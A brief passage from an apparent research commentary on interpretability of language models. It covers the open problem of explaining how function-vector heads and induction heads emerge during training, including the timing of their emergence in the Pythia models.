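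A theory that covers translation would also have to explain how some heads learn to represent the task while others retrieve the word. Şahin and colleagues cite a study by Minegishi and colleagues (2025) of non-exact copying in a synthetic setting, which may be a starting point. Timing is a further challenge because the three-step theorem describes only the first few gradient steps, while function-vector heads in the Pythia models appeared about 15,000 steps after induction heads and continued to strengthen until the end of training.
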